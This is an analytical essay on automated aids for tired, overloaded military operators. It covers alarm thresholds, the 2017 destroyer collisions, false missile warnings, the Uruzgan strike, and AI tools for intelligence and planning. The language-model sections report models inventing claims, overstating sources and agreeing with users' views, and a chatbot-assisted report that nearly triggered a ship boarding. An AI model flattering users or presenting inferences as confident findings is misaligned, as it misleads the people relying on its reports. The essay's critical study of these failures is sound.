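Signal detection theory applies to an automated aid as well as to a human observer, with threats as the signals and harmless contacts as the noise. The aid's sensitivity, d′, depends on its sensors and software, but someone chooses the threshold at which it alerts.

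Suppose an aid scores 10,000 contacts, of which 10 are threats. It flags 95 percent of the threats and 2 percent of the other contacts. On average, that gives 9.5 correct alerts and about 200 false ones (0.02 × 9,990), so only about 4.5 percent of the alerts are real, even though the aid classifies 98 percent of all contacts correctly. The share of false alerts is larger than in the earlier example because threats are rarer here (1 in 1,000) than overloaded minutes were there (1 in 20). If each alert takes two minutes to check, the crew will spend about seven hours checking alerts, with less than twenty minutes of that on real threats.

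The table shows the effect of moving the threshold on the same aid, with a d′ of 3.7, assuming that the scores of threats and of harmless contacts both follow normal curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Threats flagged (of 10) | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Best if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 848 | 1.2% | 5,800 false alarms |
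| Middle | 9.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 4.5% | 470 false alarms |
| High | 7.9 | 2.1 | 20 | 28% | 22 false alarms |

The last column comes from a standard rule. Let p be the share of contacts that are threats, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. The expected cost is lowest if the aid raises an alert whenever

P(score | threat) / P(score | harmless) > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_F / C_M]

The left side is how much more often a threat produces that score than a harmless contact does. The threshold rises as threats become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful. A missile that sinks a ship surely does more harm than 470 wasted checks, so by this rule a warship should accept the low threshold and its 858 alerts. But the rule assumes that the eight-hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first and that the crew checks every alert with equal care, and neither is likely on an overloaded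 watch.

Better sensitivity would help, but for half the alerts to be real while the aid still caught 95 percent of threats, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. Adding a second sensor is often cheaper. If a second aid with the same error rates but independent errors checked each of the 209 alerts, 9 real alerts and 4 false ones would remain. The benefit shrinks if the same conditions, such as rain, cause errors in both sensors.

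The person who checks the alerts is also searching for something rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. When only one alert in 22 is real, a checker may well dismiss some of the threats that the aid caught.

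### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of trust in an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, because the operator learns that an alarm often means nothing, and misses should reduce reliance, because the operator learns that the alarm can stay silent when something is wrong.

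Dixon and Wickens found roughly this pattern in 2006 in a drone-control simulation. When the aid gave many false alarms, operators did worse at dealing with the system failures it was meant to report. When it missed many failures, they did worse at their other tasks, presumably because they kept checking the gauges themselves.

A year later, in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that the two were not fully separate. They had 32 students do a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid that tended to miss failures seemed to reduce only reliance, but one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. This is probably because every false alarm is conspicuous and makes the whole device look unreliable, while a miss may go unnoticed.

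The effect may be weaker among professionals who can assess the situation for themselves. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined real conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the alerts were false. They found little sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts had begun to ignore alerts. Controllers had often seen the conflict before the alert came. A watchstander who has seen nothing can judge an alert only by the aid's past reliability.

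None of these experiments tested the effect of lost sleep. Sleepy watchstanders could plausibly rely more on the absence of an alert, since doing so takes no effort, and a run of false alarms would be harder for them to handle than for rested ones. Inquiries into the two destroyer collisions of 2017 give some idea of what happens on a real watch, although they can't isolate causes as an experiment can.

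### USS Fitzgerald

At 01:30 on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal collided off Japan, and seven of the destroyer's sailors died. Visibility was about ten miles. The ACX Crystal was on the Fitzgerald's starboard side, so the international rules required the Fitzgerald to keep clear.

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the hours of a crew that had been working since morning. The officer of the deck, in charge of the bridge, had been up since 04:00 the previous day with a one-hour nap. Her assistant had been working since 07:00 and had also napped for an hour. The officer in charge of the combat information centre, an internal room where sailors piece together the tactical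 picture, had not rested at all. One operator there was falling asleep, so his supervisor made him stand.

The captain left the bridge at about 23:00, after doubling the distance the ship could stray from its planned track before the officer of the deck had to call him. This in effect raised an alert threshold. He told investigators that the change gave the officer more room to avoid traffic and let him "get a little more sleep before the next day".

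His standing orders also required her to call him about any ship due to pass within three nautical miles. She reported one group of ships at about 00:33 and no others after that. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* list ten other passes inside three miles between 23:50 and 01:08, one of them at about 650 yards, though the list may count some ships twice. An automatic alarm set to the captain's limit would have sounded for all of them. None ended in a collision, so the officer would have had an hour to get used to dismissing the alarm by the time the ACX Crystal approached.

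The Fitzgerald had other aids that its crew did not use. Merchant ships broadcast their name, position, course and speed over the automatic identification system (AIS), and a laptop on the Fitzgerald received these broadcasts and could calculate closest approaches. The bridge's main radar, the SPS-73, fed its targets to electronic charts on the bridge and in the combat information centre. But the sailors tracking ships in that centre did not look at the chart and kept using another radar, the SPS-67, although its picture was cluttered. The US Navy found that watchstanders had not tuned the radars properly and that supervisors had come to accept faulty equipment as routine. The Fitzgerald's lookouts watched only the port side while three ships approached from starboard.

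At about 01:20, the assistant saw the ACX Crystal through large binoculars and then suggested slowing down, but the officer of the deck thought that would make matters worse. The inquiries disagree about which ship she was following on radar. The NTSB thinks she was tracking the ACX Crystal, which the ARPA predicted would pass 0.75 miles astern. The Japan Transport Safety Board thinks the destroyer's crew was probably watching another container ship, sailing parallel and to the north, and the Navy left the question open.

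If the NTSB is right, the prediction was reasonable until the destroyer turned. At 01:22, someone ordered a course change from 190° to 200°, and investigators never learned why. Their reconstruction shows that without the turn, the Fitzgerald would have passed about half a mile ahead of the container ship. After the turn, the officer needed a new warning that the predicted gap had almost disappeared. An alarm that another ship was near would have given her no new information. The ship was steady on the new course by 01:24, so a warning about the gap could have left about six minutes to respond. If the Japanese board is right instead, clear labels matching each radar track to the lights outside would have been more useful.

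The NTSB concluded that several watchstanders were probably acutely fatigued and that this impaired their awareness of the situation, but it also found poor training and almost no communication between the bridge and the combat information centre. The watch officer on the ACX Crystal also responded late, although he had had 12.5 hours of rest in the previous 24. His radar was tracking more than two dozen other ships, but he never started a track on the destroyer, so his ARPA could not calculate how close it would come. Another container ship nearby had started tracking the destroyer at 7.3 miles.

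The Fitzgerald was harder for the container ship's watchstander to spot because its shape reduces its radar echo and its AIS was set to receive but not transmit. The NTSB thinks the missing AIS broadcast probably contributed to his failure to detect it early. The container ship's radar might have made up for the missing broadcast by automatically tracking every nearby echo, but this would also have produced more false tracks.

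### USS John S. McCain

Two months later, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. This crew was also tired. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) cites NTSB findings that 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of rest in the previous 24, and that the sailor at the lee helm, the control position beside the helmsman, had not slept the night before. But in this accident the ship's controls caused much of the trouble.

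At 05:19, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to control the steering and engines together. He ordered the sailor at the lee helm to take over the throttles. While making that change on the touch screens, the crew unknowingly moved the steering to the lee helm too. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course. The transfer returned the rudder to the centre, the ship began to swing left, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

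The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The two propellers' throttles were not linked, so the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller at first and slowed the right one 68 seconds later. The uneven thrust turned the ship further left. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern took control without first checking the rudder setting on their console, which was 33 degrees left. The ships collided at about 05:24.

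The steering on the USS John S. McCain worked throughout, according to the NTSB news release *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. The crew had put it in backup manual mode 43 minutes before the trouble began, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control. A transfer in normal mode required two people, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*. In backup mode, one person could take control from another without the other person knowing.

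The touch screens also gave the crew less to see and feel than levers would have. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's view that mechanical throttles give operators immediate feedback by touch. With two levers side by side, a sailor would almost certainly have noticed that only one had moved. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would fit mechanical controls to its destroyers starting the next summer, according to Professional Mariner. Poor training also contributed to the collision. Several of the sailors with control over the steering were on loan from a cruiser with a different system, and the officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer control between consoles.

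A collision alarm might have prompted the crew to sound the horn or radio the tanker, neither of which they did, but it could not have shown the helmsman where steering control had gone. A loud, plain announcement that control had moved to the lee helm could have alerted him to the mistake within seconds. Such an alert also has a much better base rate than a threat alarm, because it reports an event inside the ship's own equipment, which the software can detect almost perfectly. It would suit tired crews if the laboratory finding about announced changes also holds on a ship's bridge.

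Radar tracking was also weaker than it could have been. At about the time the steering mode changed, the sailors tracking other ships in one of the world's busiest waterways switched off automatic tracking on the SPS-67 radar and began tracking by hand. The US Navy's timeline gives no reason. Automatic tracking may have cluttered their screens or kept interrupting them, which are common reasons for switching equipment off, but this is a guess.

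### Missile warning

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever came under nuclear missile attack, so every attack warning their systems raised was false. The officers on duty had to recognize each false alarm within minutes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US and Canadian command that watches for attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Data from a test scenario had reached the live displays. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that they had detected no missiles.

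A broken chip caused the next alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980. NORAD tested its communication links by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles. The chip put 2s where some of the zeros should have been, so displays at other headquarters showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Once again the sensors showed nothing unusual. In their Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 warnings in 18 months that NORAD had to evaluate as possible attacks.

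In both cases the fault lay between the sensors and the screen. A better alert threshold would have made no difference, and calling the sensor stations directly worked because the fault did not affect them. The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the sensors themselves were wrong. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the launch of one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm before ground radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He said afterwards that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was relying on his own estimate of how likely such an attack was, and he admitted that he had not been certain.

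### Lookout and anomaly detection today

Some current aids monitor the watchstander. International rules require most merchant ships to carry a bridge alarm that the officer must reset every 3 to 12 minutes. If nobody resets it, it sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds and then in the cabin of the captain or another officer. The accident report summarised in the NTSB's *Deckhand Asleep at Helm Led to Dock Contact* recommends such alarms and longer breaks for crews who change between day and night watches, but warns that neither can remove the effects of disturbed sleep. The alarm is good at detecting someone who has fallen asleep alone, but it would not have sounded on the Fitzgerald's bridge, where six people were awake and moving about.

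Camera systems do part of the lookout's job, using ordinary and infrared cameras with image-recognition software to find vessels, including small boats that radar may miss and that carry no AIS. Orca AI and other makers publish figures showing fewer close encounters among their customers' ships. These figures are weak evidence, because the makers choose which ones to publish and a company that buys the system may also tighten its rules and training in the same year.

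Independent tests mostly use recorded images. In *MODS* (2021), Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues compared 19 obstacle-detection methods on footage from a small unmanned boat. They scored errors close to the boat separately, since a false obstacle there would make it stop or swerve unnecessarily. This is a fair way to compare software, but it does not measure whether a lookout sees more with the software than without it, or whether any benefit lasts to the end of a night watch.

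Anomaly detectors look for ships that behave strangely, such as a tanker that stops where tankers never stop. In *GeoTrackNet* (2021), Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues trained a neural network on AIS tracks to learn normal traffic in each area, then flagged tracks to which the network assigned a low probability. Their method sets the alert threshold according to the expected number of false alarms the user will accept. This is a sensible way to protect an overloaded watchstander, because the threshold can be based on how many alerts one person can check.

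The real anomalies that such a detector misses are much harder to count than its false alarms, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can have experts inspect the flagged tracks, but this measures only false alarms. They can also plant invented anomalies, though real smugglers may behave differently. A detector that reads only AIS has no data on a ship that does not transmit, so it could not have flagged the Fitzgerald.

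## Sorting and summarising intelligence

Intelligence analysts have to combine video, intercepted radio, satellite pictures, old records and other people's reports, many of which conflict, into a summary a commander can read in a minute. They usually have too much material, so some of it never reaches the commander and some arrives altered. Software can help with the volume, but a case that predates the current tools shows that important details can be lost even after someone has noticed them.

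### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of an essay on the strike, describes the passengers as civilians from poor villages, including men looking for work in Iran, students, shopkeepers and families on their way to medical appointments. A US special forces team at the village of Khod, about seven miles from the strike, had taken them for Taliban reinforcements.

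The team's ground commander could not see the vehicles. A Predator drone was filming them in infrared, and its pilot, sensor operator and mission coordinator sat at an Air Force base in Nevada. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same footage and typed what they saw into a chat window. The coordinator read the messages aloud, and the pilot radioed what he thought important to an air controller with the ground commander.

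Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the file from Major General Timothy McHale's military investigation in enough detail to trace individual messages along this chain.

| Local time | Screeners' message | What the drone crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | Possible weapon on a man in the pickup | The pilot radioed it on at once |
| 05:36 | At least one child near the SUV | The crew disputed it among themselves |
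| 05:38 | Two children at the SUV | The pilot radioed "two possible children" |
| 05:40 | A man helped a child into the SUV | A minute later, the pilot reported the possible use of human shields |

The screeners had not written "possible" about the children. The pilot later told McHale that the crew would pass on a screener's call as a "possible" if they were unsure of it themselves. This put the crew's doubts ahead of the judgement of the screeners, whose job was to interpret the video. The crew reported human shields after seeing what they took to be a scuffle in the pickup, and did not ask the screeners about it.

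The crew also gave weight to observations that told them little. The standard way to update a belief is

odds after = odds before × P(observation | hostile) / P(observation | civilian)

At 06:17 the passengers got out to pray, and the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. Devout Muslim civilians also pray at dawn, so they were almost as likely to do this as Taliban were, and it should barely have changed the crew's estimate of the odds. Earlier, the crew had seen no weapons and took this as evidence that the men were hiding them. If the crew counted both seeing a weapon and not seeing one as signs of hostility, looking for weapons could not have cleared the convoy.

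Meanwhile, the request for helicopters changed meaning as it was relayed. The ground commander had asked for an "AirTIC", an informal special forces term for getting aircraft overhead in case troops came under fire. The helicopter crews received it as a "TIC", meaning that troops were already in contact with the enemy. On the way, the lieutenant leading the helicopters radioed that they were responding to trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban.

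U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) blames the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and for ignoring or downplaying signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also criticises command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were harmless. It does not mention overload, but Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel's New York Times article *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (2011) reported that Air Force and Army officials saw it as an underlying cause. The crew was watching video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges.

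The transcript only partly supports this explanation. The crew read the messages about children and argued about them, so they had not simply overlooked them in a crowded chat window. They had already decided what the convoy was. Overload may have made it harder to reconsider, but a less busy crew with the same conviction could have made the same mistake.

Lost sleep is even harder to assess, because the published findings do not include how long anyone had been awake. The messages about children arrived at about five in the afternoon in Nevada, so the body clock probably affected the drone crew little unless they had been working nights. The body clock was a bigger risk in Kandahar, where the special forces operations centre had the drone video on a giant screen. The captain in charge there overnight had held the post for three weeks and usually monitored eight to ten operations at once.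 His three senior officers were asleep. Like the officer of the deck on the Fitzgerald, he had criteria for waking a superior but did not wake one. The centre's log has no entries for two hours after 05:36.

The screeners' commander, by contrast, had doubled the number of people at every position. According to the Los Angeles Times (2011), McHale found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had harmed the engagement. The extra staff therefore strengthened the part of the chain that was working best. An object detector might have marked the children on the video, but the crew could have dismissed its label as they dismissed the screeners' messages. Sending those messages straight to the ground commander, in their original wording, would have been more useful. A shared display can do this, although the big screen in Kandahar shows that people can have the right picture in front of them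 and not act on it.

### From raw feeds to one picture

The volume of video is a real problem, even if it does not fully explain Uruzgan. The US Air Force (2010) reported 42 round-the-clock Predator patrols that year. If the cameras ran throughout, they recorded about 1,000 hours of video a day, and watching it once would take 126 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video using software. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, grew out of that project and now covers much more than video. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes it as an AI command-and-control system nicknamed the Pentagon's "everything app". The details of how it works are not public, but the main steps are well known and resemble those of the radar tracker described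 earlier.

The system first takes in feeds such as satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units. These arrive in different formats, so it has to attach a place, a time and a source to each item before it can compare them.

Next, image-recognition software looks for objects. It has been trained on many labelled pictures to recognise a rocket launcher from above, and it draws a box around anything similar and gives the box a score. Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, one of the system's main users, identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then. Even at those rates, it could be useful for a first pass through images that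 nobody would otherwise look at, as long as no one treated an empty result as proof that nothing was there.

The system then matches detections to one another and to existing records. Suppose a drone and a satellite each find a launcher, and the two positions are 100 metres apart. If the drone's standard error is 20 metres in each direction and the satellite's is 30, the combined error is √(20² + 30²), or about 36 metres. Two sightings of the same stationary launcher would be at least that far apart only about 2 percent of the time, so the software should probably record two launchers. But if the satellite picture is an hour old, a single launcher could have driven several miles between sightings. Position is then weak evidence of whether the sightings match, and the software has to use appearance, signals or a person's judgement. A matching error can merge two objects into one, or count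 one object twice and overstate the enemy's strength.

Matching against records depends on the records being current and connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies two central failures behind the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran: an analyst's note that was missed and systems that did not exchange data.

Finally, the system ranks what it has found and shows it on one map. A commander may want air defences ranked above supply trucks. Users can click on an object to see the pictures and reports behind it. If they don't, they cannot tell whether it is supported by five good sources or one blurred photograph, because the symbol looks the same. Ranking also means that items low on the list may go unread. A tired analyst with time for 40 items will not reach the forty-first, even though it is still in the system.

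### How much labour the software saves

The best-known figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed and used Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the system could match the efficiency of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

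That would be a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. It appears to rest on the corps's own experience in those exercises rather than a trial in which a second team did the same work without Maven. The 2003 cell ran a real air campaign, with real losses and arguments between headquarters. Networks, sensors and weapons also improved over the two decades between them, and Maven accounts for only part of that change. The headcount also leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and the analysts elsewhere who supply and correct its data.

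In Manson's article, an officer in the corps's targeting team says he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This is one person's estimate, but it is easier to interpret than the hundredfold figure because it compares the same job with and without the tool. At those rates, Maven cuts the time per target by a little over 60 percent, from two minutes to 45 seconds. The hundredfold figure is far larger, which suggests that much of that saving came from reorganising the work around shared data, or from the choice of comparison.

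Neither figure measures accuracy, and neither source reports how long the users had been awake. Faster work could give tired staff more time to sleep, but armies may prefer to process more targets. Probasco describes the corps's ambition to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about what to strike and what to leave alone. In a cell of 20, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds, throughout the shift. That cell would be smaller than the old one but could be just as overloaded.

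### What language models add

Object detectors work on images and signals, but much intelligence is text. Language models, the software behind chatbots, let an analyst search this text by meaning, so a search for fuel shortages can turn up a report of trucks queuing at a depot. The models can also condense hundreds of messages into a page and draft a report in the required style.

US agencies adopted generative AI early. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open-source material and answers follow-up questions. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, then turned to OpenAI after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract because the company would not remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

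To answer a question, a typical system retrieves the passages that seem closest to it, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer and may add references. Retrieval can miss the crucial document, and the model can write something that the passages do not support or attach a reference to the wrong statement.

The best-known of these errors is invention. A language model produces text that is likely given what came before, and likely text can be false. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune that such a model is best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend" who is sometimes brilliant and sometimes makes things up. Having the model retrieve real documents before it answers reduces invention but does not end it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that work this way and found invented or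 unsupported claims in at least a sixth of the answers. Newer models should do better, but it is not publicly known how much better they do on classified military material.

Models can also lose information about sources and certainty. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of machine summaries with the original texts and with human summaries. The odds that a summary made a broader claim than its source justified were nearly five times as high for models as for people. Intelligence reports differ from scientific papers, but both depend on small qualifications such as "in this sample" or "according to one informant".

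Losing the source is particularly harmful when several reports have a common origin. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a cargo is weapons equipment, and a report saying so is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By the formula above, one such report raises the chance to 36 percent, and a second independent one raises it to 74 percent. If the second report is a reworded copy of the first, the chance should stay at 36 percent. If a summary mentions "multiple reports" without tracing them, the reader cannot tell whether the chance should be 36 or 74 percent.

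Models also tend to support what the user already thinks. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five chatbots often adjusted their answers to fit a user's stated view, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written agreeable answer to a correct one. Because developers train models partly on such preferences, training can reward agreement. If an analyst asks which items on a list could belong to a nuclear programme, the model will probably name some, because many ordinary industrial goods could be used in one. Asking what the items are most likely for, without naming a suspicion, is a fairer test.

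This tendency would have been dangerous at Uruzgan. The screeners there kept reporting children after the drone crew had made plain that they did not believe it, but a model that agreed too readily might have stopped. Tired users could be especially vulnerable, because sleep-deprived people in the laboratory were poor at revising what they had learned, but none of the studies of this tendency tested tired people.

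### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command circulated a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on 18 September.

Four people told CNN that the military had planned to intercept the ship, according to the passages of CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement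 of what China would have done.

The error began with intelligence from the special operations headquarters for the Pacific about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. A manifest can be ambiguous because many goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Analysts have misread such goods without using AI. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, when the tubes were for rockets. But that assessment recorded that specialists at the Energy Department disagreed, so a careful reader could see the dispute.

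In 2026, an analyst gave a chatbot information about a manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and came to the wrong conclusion. Combining them probably hid some uncertainty, because a reader of the answer could not easily separate what the manifest listed from what the chatbot had inferred. The chatbot may also have given a cautious answer that the analyst then made firmer. CNN's account does not settle this.

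The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which may have done more harm than the original mistake. US intelligence rules require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption, so readers have some reason to trust a report that appears to follow them. But a language model can reproduce the headings and confident tone of such a report when nobody has done that work. Schuler (2026) similarly writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. A colleague might have been more suspicious of an odd answer in a chat window.

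Once the report circulated, the people planning the boarding were several steps away from the manifest. They would have had to ask for the underlying intelligence to see the problem, and apparently nobody did for some time.

Keating sees the episode as a textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible, although nothing public shows why the analyst accepted the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told him that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question or explain where their data came from. She argued that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. Veteran officials also told CNN, according to Ynetnews, that the technology increases the pressure to produce reports quickly. No account gives the analyst's workload or hours of sleep, so it is unknown whether overload or fatigue contributed.

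CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear how officials found the error. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN, and no official account seems to have appeared by early October. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on the CNN article, so they don't make it more credible. The central claim, that a false AI-assisted report led to preparations for a boarding, is fairly well supported for a secret matter, but it depends on anonymous sources.

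### What a check can catch

Sources told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying information from AI, even though the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for wide use of AI. Simple rules would help, such as requiring reports to quote the original words beside each important claim, mark statements that a model inferred, and name the first source of every item so that readers can spot duplicates. In the case of the Chinese ship, a reader who saw the manifest's wording beside the phrase "nuclear weapons program" would at least have known what to ask.

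Overloaded analysts can save time by checking a model's summary against its sources instead of reading every message. Suppose an analyst needs 30 seconds to read each of 200 messages, or 100 minutes in all. If a model reduces them to 20 statements with references, and each takes a minute to check, the analyst finishes in 20 minutes and catches most of what the model made up.

This check does not catch omissions. A summary of the Uruzgan chat could have listed a possible rifle, three vehicles moving together and men getting out to pray, but left out the children, and every statement in it would still have matched a message or the video. To find out what a summary has left out, someone has to read all the messages, which takes the full 100 minutes. A quicker safeguard is to decide in advance that some kinds of message, such as any mention of children, must bypass the summary and reach the commander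 word for word.

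## Generating options for commanders

A commander's staff usually prepares two or three courses of action, each setting out which forces do what and in what order, and the commander picks one or asks for changes. Software can now draft such plans in seconds. This automates the choice of action, the stage at which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised restraint.

### From an aim to a plan

Planning software needs the aim, the available forces, the limits on their use and information about the enemy. It generates candidate plans, discards those that break a limit, scores the rest and presents the few that score highest.

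An optimiser treats planning as a mathematical search. A simple case is matching weapons to targets. Let Vⱼ be the value of destroying target j, and pᵢⱼ the chance that weapon i destroys it. If each weapon can go to only one target, the software looks for the assignment with the highest

expected value = Σⱼ Vⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)]

where the product covers only the weapons sent to target j. Here is an example with two of each:

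| Chance of destroying the target | Radar site (value 10) | Fuel depot (value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weapon B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Sending weapon A to the depot and B to the radar site is worth 10.2. The more obvious choice is to send A to the radar site, where it does best, and B to the depot, but that is worth only 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2, or 9.2, because B is nearly useless against the depot. With ten weapons and ten targets there are ten billion possible assignments, so a person could easily miss a swap like this.

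Now suppose that B has an infrared seeker and that cloud cuts its chance of success against either target to 0.1. If nobody has entered the weather, the software still recommends the swap, even though the swap is now worth only 5.2 and the obvious assignment would be worth 8.6.

A rule-based planner works from written procedures. It might break "seize the bridge" into firing on the far bank, crossing the bridge, and holding the other side. A staff officer can trace each step back to a rule, but the planner is of little use in situations the rules don't cover.

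Language models can draft plans from a description in ordinary words. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) described an early example from the US Army's research laboratory. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the mission, extracts from doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit's type and position. The model returned several plans, each with a name, a short explanation and a command for every unit. The user could then ask for changes in plain language, and producing a final plan took a few minutes.

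COA-GPT's developers tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. They report that it produced sound plans faster than a human expert or programs trained by trial and error. But most of the enemy units defended fixed positions at the crossings, and each friendly unit followed its opening order throughout. The human feedback consisted of the same two prepared corrections every time, one of which was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The test therefore showed whether the model could use good advice, but not whether a tired commander would think of it.

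Language models also have no built-in way to guarantee that a plan leaves units enough fuel or keeps two of them from needing the same road at once. A sensible design would use the model to turn the commander's words into aims and limits, an optimiser to search for options, and a simulation to score them.

### When the stated aim leaves something out

The game gave 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It took away 10 for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat back over a bridge. Pulling a damaged unit back across the river therefore carried the same penalty as losing it, which few commanders would accept. The score also had no term for civilians, so a plan that shelled a village beside the bridge would have scored the same as one that went round it.

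Planning software needs a score to compare options, just as game-playing software does, but leaving something out of the score matters far more in a real operation than in a game. A staff officer normally knows to spare a hospital without being told, whereas someone has to write that into the software as a limit or a penalty. If nobody does, the commander may notice the omission only when the software produces a strange plan. A plan that looks normal is more dangerous, because nothing about it prompts the commander to ask what is missing.

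### The DASH experiments

The most widely quoted figures on machine-generated options come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force held three of these two-week experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. Programmers, mostly from private companies, built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each experiment covered one of them.

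| Experiment (2025) | Task | Software, or people using it | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions against an object are possible, allowed and desirable | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; errors "on par" | No public figures |
| DASH 2, July | Choose the best weapon for a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds; 30 times as many options overall; errors "on par" | 3 options in about 16 minutes; no public error rate |
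| DASH 3, September | Build a full course of action | Under a minute; "up to 90%" faster; best tool 97% viable | About 19 minutes; 48% viable |

In DASH 1, US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. This is probably the most useful speed figure in the series because it covers people and software working together. However, everyone used the software second, so practice could explain part of the gain, and the second scenario may have been easier.

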